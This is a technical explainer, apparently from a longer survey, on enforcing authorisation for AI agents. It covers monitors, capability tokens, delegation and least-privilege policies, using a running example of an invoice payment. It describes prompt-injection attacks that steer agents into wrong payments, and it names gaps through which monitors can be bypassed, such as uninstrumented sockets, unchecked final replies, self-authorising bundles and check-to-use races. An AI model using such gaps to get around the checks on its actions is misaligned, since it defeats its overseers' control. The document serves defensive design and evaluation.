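Labels are safe when they can only make the outcome stricter. If the model marks an invoice as suspicious, the state machine can send it to a person even when the company's rules would have allowed automatic payment. The set of permitted actions then varies with the model's output, which the condition strictly forbids, but it never grows beyond what the rules allow. A misled model could make finance review many harmless invoices, but it could not release a payment.

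### Judging a proposal by the state before it

A request can also contain a change to the rules or records that will judge it, such as "register this account, then pay into it". As the first section described, *Beyond Memory* evaluates such bundles against the state before the change. Its "continuity kernel", which controls updates to the stored state of long-running agents, does this through a fixed order of operations. With $\Gamma$ as the current authority records, $\tau$ as the proposal, $W$ as the evidence and $a$ as the requested changes to authority, the kernel evaluates

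$$\text{Authorize}_{\Gamma}(\tau, W) \quad\text{and only then computes}\quad \Gamma' = F(\Gamma, a).$$

If the kernel consulted $\Gamma'$ instead, it would find the account in the new records because the proposal put it there. Any proposal could then pass by including its own permission.

An agent might split the bundle and submit the registration first. The payment would then legitimately pass the monitor's check, because the account would already be in the register. The ordering rule doesn't prevent this, so registering an account needs a guard at least as strict as the one for paying into a new account. With such a guard, every later permission traces back either to the starting records or to a change that the existing records allowed.

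The kernel also requires each proposal to name the exact version of the state it starts from, and accepts at most one successor to any version. Suppose €5,800 of the daily ceiling remains and two proposals for €4,200 each arrive together. Either fits within the limit, but both together exceed it. The kernel accepts one, which creates a new version, and rejects the other because it names the old version. Faramesh, by contrast, updates its spending totals only after an action runs, so both payments could receive permits based on the same total. The state hash in the second permit should expose the problem, but only if the executor compares it with the current state after the first payment has updated the total.

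Each proposal to the kernel ends in one of four ways. Commit installs the change, Reject records a permanent failure, Quarantine stores the material without letting it take effect, and Defer means required evidence was unavailable. All four are final for that proposal, so a new attempt needs a new identifier. A trusted service collects the evidence, which stops an agent from forcing a Defer by leaving out an inconvenient fact. *Beyond Memory* reports that an automated search of a small model of the protocol found no violations in about 2.8 million reachable states, but the search did not check any particular implementation.

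### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules depend on how an earlier event relates to the present one, not just on a balance or a register entry. For example, "Pay a new account only if finance approved this account for this payment" requires an earlier approval that matches both the account and the payment. A designer could add a state variable for each such rule, but this becomes awkward when several agents work at once and events have no single order.

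Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep the history as a graph instead. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases in which every query on a finite set of facts terminates with a definite answer. A rule for the invoice might be:

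```
Allow(a) :- Payment(a), DependsOn(a, p),
            FinanceApproval(p), SameAccount(a, p).
```

A FORGE rule can allow a payment if the payment depends on an earlier approval from finance for the same account. A rule can also derive Deny, which overrides Allow. If no rule derives either, FORGE uses a default that the operator chooses, so the system fails closed only if that default is denial.

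One test used a group of agents that query a US drug-label database. Each agent session needed a supervisor's approval before it could read the labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none in another 15 trials and still reached the correct answer every time. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE, compared with 59.4 without it. After a refusal, the agent received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again.

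Enforcement can also help agents finish their tasks. When FORGE enforced the airline's rules on a customer service benchmark, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse.

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on complete mediation and on "faithful observation", meaning that the facts given to the policy correctly describe what happened. FORGE doesn't detect actions that bypass its instrumented code, such as a program writing data directly to a network socket. On a prompt-injection benchmark, a few attacks still succeeded through the agent's final text reply, which that deployment did not check.

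Approvals require more faithful observation than Palumbo and colleagues suggest. FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message in the model's context, which can add surplus edges to the graph. They describe these edges as conservative because they can cause extra blocking. This is true for a rule that denies actions with a suspicious history. But if a rule allows actions with an approval in their history, a surplus edge can allow an action by linking it to an unrelated approval from earlier in the conversation. The invoice rule includes the `SameAccount` condition for this reason.

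### What a monitor cannot make happen

FORGE belongs to a line of work on security automata, which Fred Schneider introduced around 2000. A security automaton follows a program's steps and has a transition for each acceptable one. If the program attempts a step with no transition, the monitor stops it. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

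Formally, let $\Gamma$ now stand for the set of acceptable runs. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run $x$ goes wrong at some definite point $i$, after which no continuation $y$ can repair it:

$$x \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i\ \ \forall y:\ \ x_{\le i}\,y \notin \Gamma .$$

The rule "No payment goes to an account that finance has not approved" fits this definition because a violation happens at a single step, which the monitor can block.

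"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. However long an invoice has waited, the company could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule has definitely failed. Stopping the program would only ensure that the payment never happens. A 30-day deadline lets the monitor detect the failure, but a monitor that can only refuse steps still cannot make the payment. For that, the company needs something else, such as a scheduler that retries or a person who works through the overdue list.

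*Beyond Memory* explicitly limits its guarantees to safety, not availability. Fatmi lists a liveness guarantee, that every submitted action eventually yields a decision, but DEFER and DENY count as decisions. A monitor that refused everything would satisfy this guarantee and all the safety guarantees, so figures for blocked attacks mean little without figures for completed work.

### The invoice from proposal to payment

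Suppose finance approves the new account in the morning and the company sends its payments at four in the afternoon. In between, the supplier calls to say the account in the email was wrong.

| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | The model submits the form for €4,200 | Proposed |
| 09:02 | Software converts the form and computes its hash | Evaluating |
| 09:02 | The amount and delivery pass, but the account is not in the register | Deferred |
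| 11:30 | Finance calls the supplier on a number already on file and approves the account | Evaluating |
| 11:30 | All guards pass, and the monitor issues a permit valid until 17:00 | Permitted |
| 14:10 | The supplier corrects the details, and finance withdraws the approval | Permitted, but out of date |
| 16:00 | The executor compares the permit with the current records and finds a mismatch | Evaluating |
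| 16:00 | The account no longer has an approval | Deferred |
| 16:20 | Finance rejects the old proposal | Denied |

The corrected account needs a new proposal with its own hash and approval. Once that proposal reaches Permitted, the executor marks the permit as used and sends the payment. Faramesh's machine has no states beyond this point, so the company has to add some for what happens at the bank, such as sent, confirmed and unknown. If the bank's reply is lost, the payment's state is unknown, and the executor must find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

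Security engineers call the interval between the check at 11:30 and the action at 16:00 the gap between time of check and time of use. A decision that was right at the check can be wrong by the time the program acts on it. How the state machine can detect the error depends on what changed.

If someone alters the account number in the request itself, the hash no longer matches the permit and the executor refuses the request. This works only if the form contains the account number. If the form contained only the supplier's name and the executor looked up the account at four o'clock, a change to the register would redirect the money without changing the hash.

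In the example, the request stays the same but the approval is withdrawn, so the hash still matches and the executor has to check the records again. A Faramesh permit can carry a hash of the state for this purpose. If that hash covers everything, a payment to any other supplier invalidates the permit, but if it covers too little, the withdrawn approval goes unnoticed. For this payment, it should cover at least the approval, the supplier's register entry and the remaining daily ceiling. An expiry time is a cruder safeguard and would not have stopped the payment on its own, because the permit was valid until 17:00.

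Fatmi claims that expiry and revocation avoid the ambiguity between check and use, but later concedes that removing such races entirely would require locking all the relevant state. *Beyond Memory* does this briefly. It finishes the slow work first, including model calls and human review, then opens a database transaction that locks the relevant records, checks them again and commits the change. If finance withdraws the approval before the transaction, the check fails, and a withdrawal attempted during the transaction has to wait.

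The bank is outside that database, so the transaction cannot include the transfer. *Beyond Memory* recommends committing an intent to act and having a separate process deliver it in a form that lets the receiver recognise duplicates. If approval is withdrawn after the commit but before the bank accepts the transfer, the payment still goes ahead unless the delivery process checks the approval again just before sending. Once the bank has accepted the transfer, finance can only ask for the money back.

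## What do capabilities add to a permission check?

The state machine keeps the bank credentials away from the model, but the payment program still holds them and uses them for whoever sends it an acceptable request. Security researchers call such a program a deputy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" of a deputy that went wrong about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

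Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX so that it could save them. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory and opened the file, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

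The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse every file in SYSX, but some users may legitimately write there. Refusing BILL by name would mean updating the compiler whenever Tymshare added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own rights or the user's, but some programs turned out to need more than two sets of rights, and other things besides files needed protecting.

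The invoice assistant is in the compiler's position if it holds the company's general bank login. The email's sender has no rights at the bank, but supplies the account number that the assistant copies into a transfer. The bank then checks the company's login, which allows transfers to any account.

Moving the login to a separate payment program reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose payroll uses the same program. If the invoice assistant proposes a payment to an employee's account, a guard that only checks whether the account is registered will approve the payment. The company can add a rule for each such case, but the rules can accumulate. Hardy's last list of conditions for opening a file at Tymshare needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

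### A name that carries its own right

Hardy's solution is the capability, a single reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The term comes from *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn about a hypothetical operating system. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they wanted one mechanism for sharing, protection, debugging and naming objects.

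In such a system, the kernel (the protected core of the operating system) keeps a list of capabilities for each process, and the process refers to a capability by its position in that list. A process can supply any number, but the number only selects from that process's own list.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, the standard modern treatment, defines a reference as something that inseparably combines the designation of an object, the permission to access it and the means of access. A capability is then a reference to anything other than plain data. Miller lists the only ways in which a program, Bob, can come to hold a capability to another program, Carol:

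- Bob had it when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
- Bob's creator already held it and gave it to Bob at creation.
- A third program that holds capabilities to both Bob and Carol passes it on.

Knowing Carol's name is not on the list.

Some papers on AI agents use the word "capability" differently. For example, CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, attaches "capabilities" to data. These are provenance tags that control information flow by restricting how a program may use a value. They don't give whoever holds the value a right to act. The word has another meaning in Unix-like systems, where POSIX capabilities are a fixed set of flags for broad powers such as changing the owner of any file.

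### How the general licence disappears

Most systems use access control lists instead. Each resource has a list of who may use it, and the system checks that list for the requester's identity. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access control list is one column and a list of capabilities is one row. Many people therefore concluded that the two are equivalent.

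Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reply that the table is only a snapshot, which leaves out how rights change and how a program refers to a resource. With an access control list, the program refers to the resource by a separate name, such as a filename, that carries no right. The right comes from the identity the program runs under. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, because the program uses the right without selecting it. They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy.

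With capabilities, the compiler story goes like this:

1. The user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a filename. A user with no capability to BILL has nothing to give.
2. The compiler already holds a capability to the statistics file, which Tymshare gave it at installation.
3. The compiler writes debugging output through the user's capability and statistics through its own. By choosing the file, it also chooses whose right to use.
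4. The operating system never looks up what the compiler may do in general, so Tymshare can withdraw the licence for SYSX.

The reference must both name a resource and carry permission to use it. If a program holds keys separately from resource names, it has no ambient authority, because it must present a key. But if it tries every key it holds until one works, it can be confused as easily as Tymshare's compiler. Miller and colleagues also accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

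For the invoice, the payment program would accept payee references instead of account numbers. The supplier register issues a reference for each registered account, and a new account has none until finance approves it. An email is text, so it cannot contain a reference. Only payroll receives references to employees' accounts, so the invoice assistant cannot pay an employee, and the guard needs no special rule to prevent it.

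The assistant can still use the wrong reference if it holds several, so it should receive only those needed for this invoice. Choosing them is a separate problem. The guards for delivery, the €5,000 limit and the daily ceiling are still needed, because they depend on facts that may change after the register issues the reference.

### Counting indirect effects

Miller's distinction between permission and authority explains why a list of credential holders does not reliably show who can cause a payment. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the password file and Bob may not, but Bob can send Alice messages and she writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority to change the file, but not permission. In the separated build, the model is in Bob's position.

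Nobody can generally calculate the exact authority a component will eventually have, since that depends on what every program along the way does. Miller uses upper bounds instead:

$$EP \subseteq EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA,$$

where $EP$ is the direct permissions a component will eventually hold, $EA$ its actual eventual authority, $BA$ a bound that takes the behaviour of some programs into account, and $TA$ a bound based only on which programs can reach which others.

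At the bank, the model's $EP$ is empty, which makes the model look safer than it is. Its $TA$ includes every payment the payment program could make, because the model can send the program proposals. $BA$ is the useful bound because it leaves out payments that the guards refuse, but it is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of how the payment program behaves.

### Can a company take a capability back?

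A standard objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them, because only the holder can remove a capability from the holder's list. Miller and colleagues agree that nobody else can remove the capability, but show how to revoke the access it gives. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She creates a forwarder that passes messages on to Carol, gives Bob a capability to the forwarder and keeps a switch that controls it. When she turns the forwarder off, Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer gives him access to Carol. If Bob has passed it to someone else, that person's access ends too. Redell described this scheme in 1974.

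Forwarding works only if Carol doesn't give Bob a direct reference to herself in one of her replies. Miller's fix is a "membrane", which puts a forwarder with the same switch around every capability that passes between them in either direction. A membrane cannot take back data, so if the assistant has already read a supplier's bank details, it still has them after its access to the register is turned off.

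Forwarders also make auditing harder. If a security officer asks for a list of everyone with permission to use Carol, it will include the forwarder but not Bob. Miller points out that Alice causes this problem by following good practice.

### Can a capability system keep secrets in?

The other objection concerns confinement, which means stopping a program from passing on rights or information. Boebert's 1984 argument uses two security levels, secret and public. A program at the public level has a capability to write to a public file, and stores the capability in that file. A program at the secret level may read public files, so it can read the capability and use it to copy secrets into the public file.

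The attack works only if programs can pass capabilities wherever they can pass data. Most capability systems separate the two, so the secret program can read the text in the public file but can't take a capability from it. Alice also can't pass a capability to Bob unless she already holds a capability to Bob. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with these separate controls can enforce confinement. A later capability-based kernel, seL4, has its own machine-checked proofs.

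In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute the supposed impossibility results to analyses that considered only how permissions were arranged and ignored what programs do with them. Gutmann (2015), in a mailing-list reply about *Capability Myths Demolished*, objects that carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth, whether or not the solutions work in practice. That is a fair warning about deployment, but Boebert made an impossibility claim, which a single working design is enough to refute.

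The replies depend on the kind of capability a system uses. Miller and colleagues agree that both objections are correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys, and that Boebert's result holds wherever a system cannot tell capabilities from data. The API keys and access tokens that agents normally use are strings, so the objections apply to them unless the designer adds other protection.

### Why the model should hold only a handle

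In Miller's model, only knowledge limits access to data, so anyone who can work out somebody's private key has access to it. If a bank password appears in a language model's context, the language model can copy it into an email, a log or a web address, and prompt injection can make it do so.

The model should therefore hold at most a handle, a label such as "payee-1" that refers to an entry in a list kept by other software. The kernel keeps the same kind of list for each process. The software should identify the session from the authenticated connection, not from anything the model writes, so that a leaked handle is useless in any other session.

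A custodian is a program that keeps the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Zhou and Zhang describe two versions. In MiniScope, the custodian handles requests within one session and never shows the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and the custodian checks that approval before performing the matching operation.

The difference matters because the custodian is another deputy. If it adds the bank password to every request the assistant sends to the bank, the password is safe from theft, but the assistant can still do anything the login allows. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) lists this misuse as a separate threat, in which a proxy uses a secret it holds for an unauthorised act. A separate mechanism has to limit how the secret is used.

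### Tokens for one exact action

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, like cash. A designer can bind a token to its holder, who must then also prove possession of a separate key, or to one action, so that it works only for that action. These protect against different failures:

| Token | If a thief copies it | If the assistant is misled into a different payment |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bearer token | The thief can use it freely | The payment goes through |
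| Bound to the holder | Useless without the holder's key | The payment goes through if it is within the token's scope |
| Bound to one action | The thief can trigger only that payment | The adapter refuses |
| Bound to both | Useless without the holder's key | The adapter refuses |

The permits and tokens in the Faramesh design and Gong and colleagues' finance design are bound to an action. Das proposes binding to both. In Das's design, a protected component checks the proposed act and issues an authority tied to the act's hash. The "finality sink" is the last component that can prevent the effect. Like the executor in the earlier invoice example, it compares the authority with the current records and marks it as used. It also checks the holder's key and confirms that the authority names this sink. The sink must also cover other routes to the same effect, so the agent cannot make a blocked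 payment by clicking through the bank's website.

Das's 2026 proposals are individual Internet-Drafts. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has not endorsed them, and this draft is labelled as work in progress. Pending patent applications cover some of its concepts.

The draft reports that a reference implementation passed all 58 of its tests, with a $50 refund as the main example. The tests altered fields such as the destination, purpose and arguments after approval, reused spent authorities and presented one sink's authority to another. They cover a good range of failures, but they come with the implementation and test cases its author anticipated. The title refers to "hardware-enforced" control, but the tests ran as an ordinary Python program on Linux with test keys, so they provide no evidence about the hardware protection.

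### Delegation between agents

An assistant may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which then needs some of the assistant's rights. Attenuation means passing on a grant with fewer rights than one holds.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder do this without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key $K$ and computes a keyed fingerprint (a message authentication code, or MAC) of the token's identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, uses the previous fingerprint as its key:

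$$t_0 = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{id}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{t_{i-1}}(c_i).$$

The holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the last fingerprint. With $t_i$, the holder can add another caveat $c_{i+1}$ and compute $t_{i+1}$. Removing $c_i$ would require $t_{i-1}$, which nobody can feasibly recover from $t_i$. The verifier knows $K$, recomputes the chain and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If $G$ is the set of actions that the original grant allows and $C_i$ the set that satisfies caveat $i$, the token allows

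$$G \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n \subseteq G.$$

The mathematics guarantees that a sub-agent's token is no broader than its parent token, but not that the caveats are sensible. If a model chooses the caveats, it may choose badly, though the token's permissions will always stay within $G$.

The guarantee also applies to each token separately. Suppose an assistant with a token for payments up to €5,000 gives each of two sub-agents a copy limited to €4,200. Each copy is narrower than the original, but together they allow €8,400 in payments. To prevent this, the company needs a shared record, such as one budget or one single-use identifier for all the copies.

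The alternative is to ask the issuer for a weaker token. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026) describes this exchange as the basic way to narrow random opaque tokens, such as many used in OAuth, the common standard for delegated access to web services. The issuer must be reachable, but it can record or refuse each delegation.

Withdrawing a delegated grant normally withdraws everything derived from it, which gets complicated when agents share a helper. Suppose the invoice assistant and an audit assistant both use a currency-conversion agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes single links in the delegation graph, so the conversion agent would keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remained valid.

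### What four agent frameworks provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether common agent software supplies any of this. They work for VotalAI, which sells an authorisation product. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen or replayed token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They also listed eight requirements, including attenuation, holder-bound tokens, revocation and decisions made outside the model.

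LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents, while MCP (the Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Software | What Dantuluri and Sundi did | Threats the defaults prevent | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real workflow with a scripted agent instead of a model | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
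| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 authorisation rules | Read the specification | Token replay, in part | One fully, five in part |

Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software. The analysis also concerns the frameworks' defaults, and users can add an authorisation system, so it doesn't show that any particular company's agent is unprotected. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit that also found that LangGraph doesn't check the actual arguments of a model's tool calls by default.

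The MCP ratings are less reliable. The study rates MCP as partially supporting key rotation and revocation in its comparison of frameworks, but as not supporting them in its comparison of standards. For audit records, the standards comparison gives MCP the higher rating. In both comparisons, MCP doesn't provide attenuation from one agent to the next. Its main protection is that each token works only with the server it was issued for.

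Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that checks every tool call and issues narrower, holder-bound tokens for sub-agents. A compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 with a broad bearer token. This follows from the design, because the broker allows exactly what the parent delegated and the simulated tasks were small. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but guessing a valid fingerprint is practically impossible, so this mostly confirms that the broker checks fingerprints. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token.

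They claim to have blocked the confused deputy, which they define as an agent using legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. A broker can stop this only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. If the assistant may pay either of two suppliers and an email persuades it to pay the wrong one, the token is valid and the broker allows the payment. The tests involved no live model, and the code is not public.

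### A token for one €4,200 payment

Suppose the supplier corrects its bank details and finance approves the corrected account at 10:00. The monitor permits the payment and issues a token, which the custodian stores. The assistant's model receives only the handle "payment-1". The token's fields mostly follow Das's draft, and the rules for narrowing it follow Macaroons.

| Field | Value | What a sub-agent may change |
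|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 8f31, valid for one use | Nothing, and every narrower copy keeps it |
| Action | Pay invoice 2291 | Nothing |
| Payee | The corrected account, as registered at 10:00 | Nothing |
| Amount | €4,200.00 | Nothing |
| Approval | Finance's approval for this account and invoice | Nothing |
| Place of use | The company's bank adapter | Nothing |
| Holder | The invoice assistant's workload key | Only the issuer can replace it |
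| Expiry | 17:00 | May make it earlier |
| Further conditions | None | May add some, such as "only in the 16:00 batch" |

The sub-agent cannot even reduce the amount. A payment of €4,000 is a different action with a different hash, so it needs a new proposal. With a broader grant, such as "pay this supplier up to €5,000 this week", the assistant could lower the limit to €4,200 before passing it on. The broader grant means the monitor makes fewer decisions, but it gives a misled agent more freedom to make a wrong payment.

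Attenuation cannot change the holder either. Caveats only accumulate, so if the assistant added one naming the sub-agent as holder, the token would require both keys. The assistant instead exchanges the token with the issuer for one bound to the sub-agent's key. The new token keeps the identifier 8f31, so the two tokens together still allow only one payment.

At 16:00, the sub-agent presents the handle. The custodian supplies the token and the proof of the sub-agent's key, and the bank adapter checks every field against the request and the current records. The adapter marks the identifier 8f31 as used, then sends the transfer. If the sub-agent submits the request again, the adapter refuses it because the identifier has already been used. It also refuses the assistant's original token, which has the same identifier. Even before 16:00, a thief with a copy of the token can't use it without the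 key. Other services refuse the token because it is valid only at the bank adapter.

This works only if every copy of the adapter uses the same record. Two adapters with separate databases could each accept 8f31 once and pay the supplier twice. The adapter marks the token before sending the transfer because, if it sent the transfer first and then crashed, the token would still look unused and a retry could pay €4,200 again. A crash after marking the token but before sending the transfer leaves the supplier unpaid until someone checks with the bank and requests a new token.

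## How is least privilege set when the plan is not known in advance?

A token for one €4,200 payment is easy to write once finance knows the payee, the amount and the invoice number. But the assistant needs some rights while it is finding out these details. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would limit those rights to what the job requires.

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows in advance which rights a program needs. A developer can read the code of a payroll program and list the files it opens. An agent told to "deal with this week's supplier invoices" chooses its steps as it reads, and the account to pay appears only in the invoice. If the company grants rights for every step the agent might take, the agent has far more access than it needs, but with rights only for the foreseeable steps, it cannot finish when it needs to take a step nobody foresaw.

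Rights also need limits at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists these levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the call contains, what data comes back and what rights a sub-agent receives.

Developers often grant more privileges than a task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills and classed 6,590, just under a tenth, as over-privileged because they included actions beyond the user's task. The detector makes some mistakes, so the count is approximate.

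### Fixed rules for each tool

The simplest answer is for an administrator to write a fixed rule for each tool. The company's payment rule is an example. Its conditions refer to the supplier register, the delivery records and the amount, so nobody needs to know the agent's plan.

Fixed rules work less well when the same action is right for one task and wrong for another. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 file and email tasks on a Linux machine. With no restrictions, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. Under a fixed policy that banned every change, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. Under a policy that banned only deletion, it completed 12.2 but obeyed a planted email that told it to forward messages about security flaws. Both fixed policies were extreme, so the test doesn't show how a carefully written one would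 perform.

### Rules written before the agent reads anything untrusted

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request. A language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the date, usernames and file names. The model then writes a policy that specifies, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, a condition on the arguments and a human-readable reason. Ordinary code checks every action against that policy.

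The policy model never sees the body of an email, so an instruction planted there cannot change the rules. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks. It could forward the messages only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The protection depends on what the developer trusts, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could in principle contain malicious instructions.

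*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order to coding agents. The software sets a limit on rights for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and sub-agents can only receive rights within that limit.

The drawback is that nobody can foresee an action that depends on unread content. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. In the invoice case, a policy written in advance cannot name the account. It could allow payment to any account, which is too broad, or to none, which blocks the payment. It could also allow payment to any account in the supplier register, but then most of the restriction comes from the company's fixed rule.

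### The smallest grant that covers a plan

Another approach waits until the agent has proposed a plan and then calculates the rights it needs. MiniScope, one of the custodians that Zhou and Zhang describe, selects permissions this way. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it orders permissions by which ones contain others, then uses an optimisation program to choose among the remaining options by cost. A simple version of such a program would be

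$$\min_{S} \sum_{p \in S} c(p) \quad \text{such that } S \text{ allows every call in the plan } \pi,$$

where $S$ is a set of permissions and $c(p)$ is the cost assigned to permission $p$.

A task may have no single smallest grant. To confirm a delivery, the assistant could read either the warehouse records or the warehouse manager's mailbox. Either is enough, and neither contains the other, so which grant counts as smaller depends on the weights somebody assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima* points out that MiniScope's description doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique. ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, discards cases where the comparison is ambiguous, so its scores don't cover this problem.

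A grant can also fit its plan exactly and still be larger than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other sends a broader dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, but the first needs fewer. They recommend first looking for a plan that satisfies

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g), \qquad R(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

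where $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to quality $q$, $R(\pi)$ is the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ is what the agent already has. Only if the search fails should the system ask for more. Since the agent may have to look around before it can plan at all, they also suggest granting limited rights for exploration first.

Neither calculation checks whether the plan is legitimate. If the email has led the model to plan a payment to the new account, the smallest grant that covers the plan includes permission to make that payment.

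An agent can also keep access after it no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorisation at each call from least privilege over a whole task. The assistant may need the delivery records for a minute but keep access to them all week. Every later use would pass the per-call check, because nobody has withdrawn the right. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with few rights and request more when needed, which limits their initial access but doesn't remove rights they have finished using.

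### Rights that depend on where a value came from

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) divides a grant into fields and lets only one kind of source fill each field. The user's request supplies the goal, the permitted destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool descriptions supply the form of the call, and tool results supply observed values.

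In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the text of the issue but not the name of the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, a deterministic checker rejects the call because nothing in the user's request supports that value. A list of permitted tools would not catch this, because the agent is using a permitted tool.

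In preliminary tests, the system, IntentCap, wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied. This is good evidence that distinguishing between sources matters in their design. But the tests replayed recorded events, so no attacker could respond to the checker. Zheng and colleagues leave testing attacks on a complete running agent, testing adaptive attacks and measuring delay to future work.

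In the invoice example, the email could not supply the account. Neither could the supplier register, because IntentCap treats every tool response as the same kind of source. IntentCap does allow selectors that the user authorises, so a request to "pay each supplier at its registered account" might be enough to let the register supply it. The software would still have to distinguish the register's response from the email's.

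### How Progent's rules work

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine fixed rules, rules derived from the task and updates during the work. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the invoice, it might contain:

```
allow  send_payment when { payee == "ACC-17" and amount <= 4200 }
forbid send_payment when { not (amount <= 5000) }
```

When the agent proposes a call, the software checks it against the rules for that tool. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

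The conditions can refer only to the call's arguments and constants. A rule can list registered accounts, but it cannot check whether the goods arrived or how much of the daily ceiling remains. The payment program would still need its own guards for those facts.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, Progent may update the policy in three steps:

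1. A model decides whether the call could justify an update. It sees the request and the call but not the result, which may contain an attack.
2. If so, a model writes a new policy $P'$, this time with the result in view.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether $P'$ allows any call that the current policy $P$ does not.

If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

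$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. The condition also covers substitutions. If an update replaces a registered account with a fraudster's, the new set is no larger, but it contains a call the old one didn't, so the update needs approval.

A company can add permanent "generic" rules that take priority over the policy for each task. Calls that the generic rules explicitly forbid stay forbidden. In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, the task policy applies to any call that the generic rules don't cover, and it may allow a call that the generic rules alone would have blocked by default. The algorithm therefore doesn't support their claim that the combined policy never allows more than the generic rules do. The company should write its €5,000 limit as a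 "forbid" rule rather than rely on the lack of an "allow" rule for larger payments.

### What the fall from 39.9% to 1.0% measures

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

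Shi and colleagues configured Progent to accept every wider policy automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low rate of 1.0% therefore shows that the policy model usually wrote sensible rules even after reading the attack, but it doesn't test the approval step.

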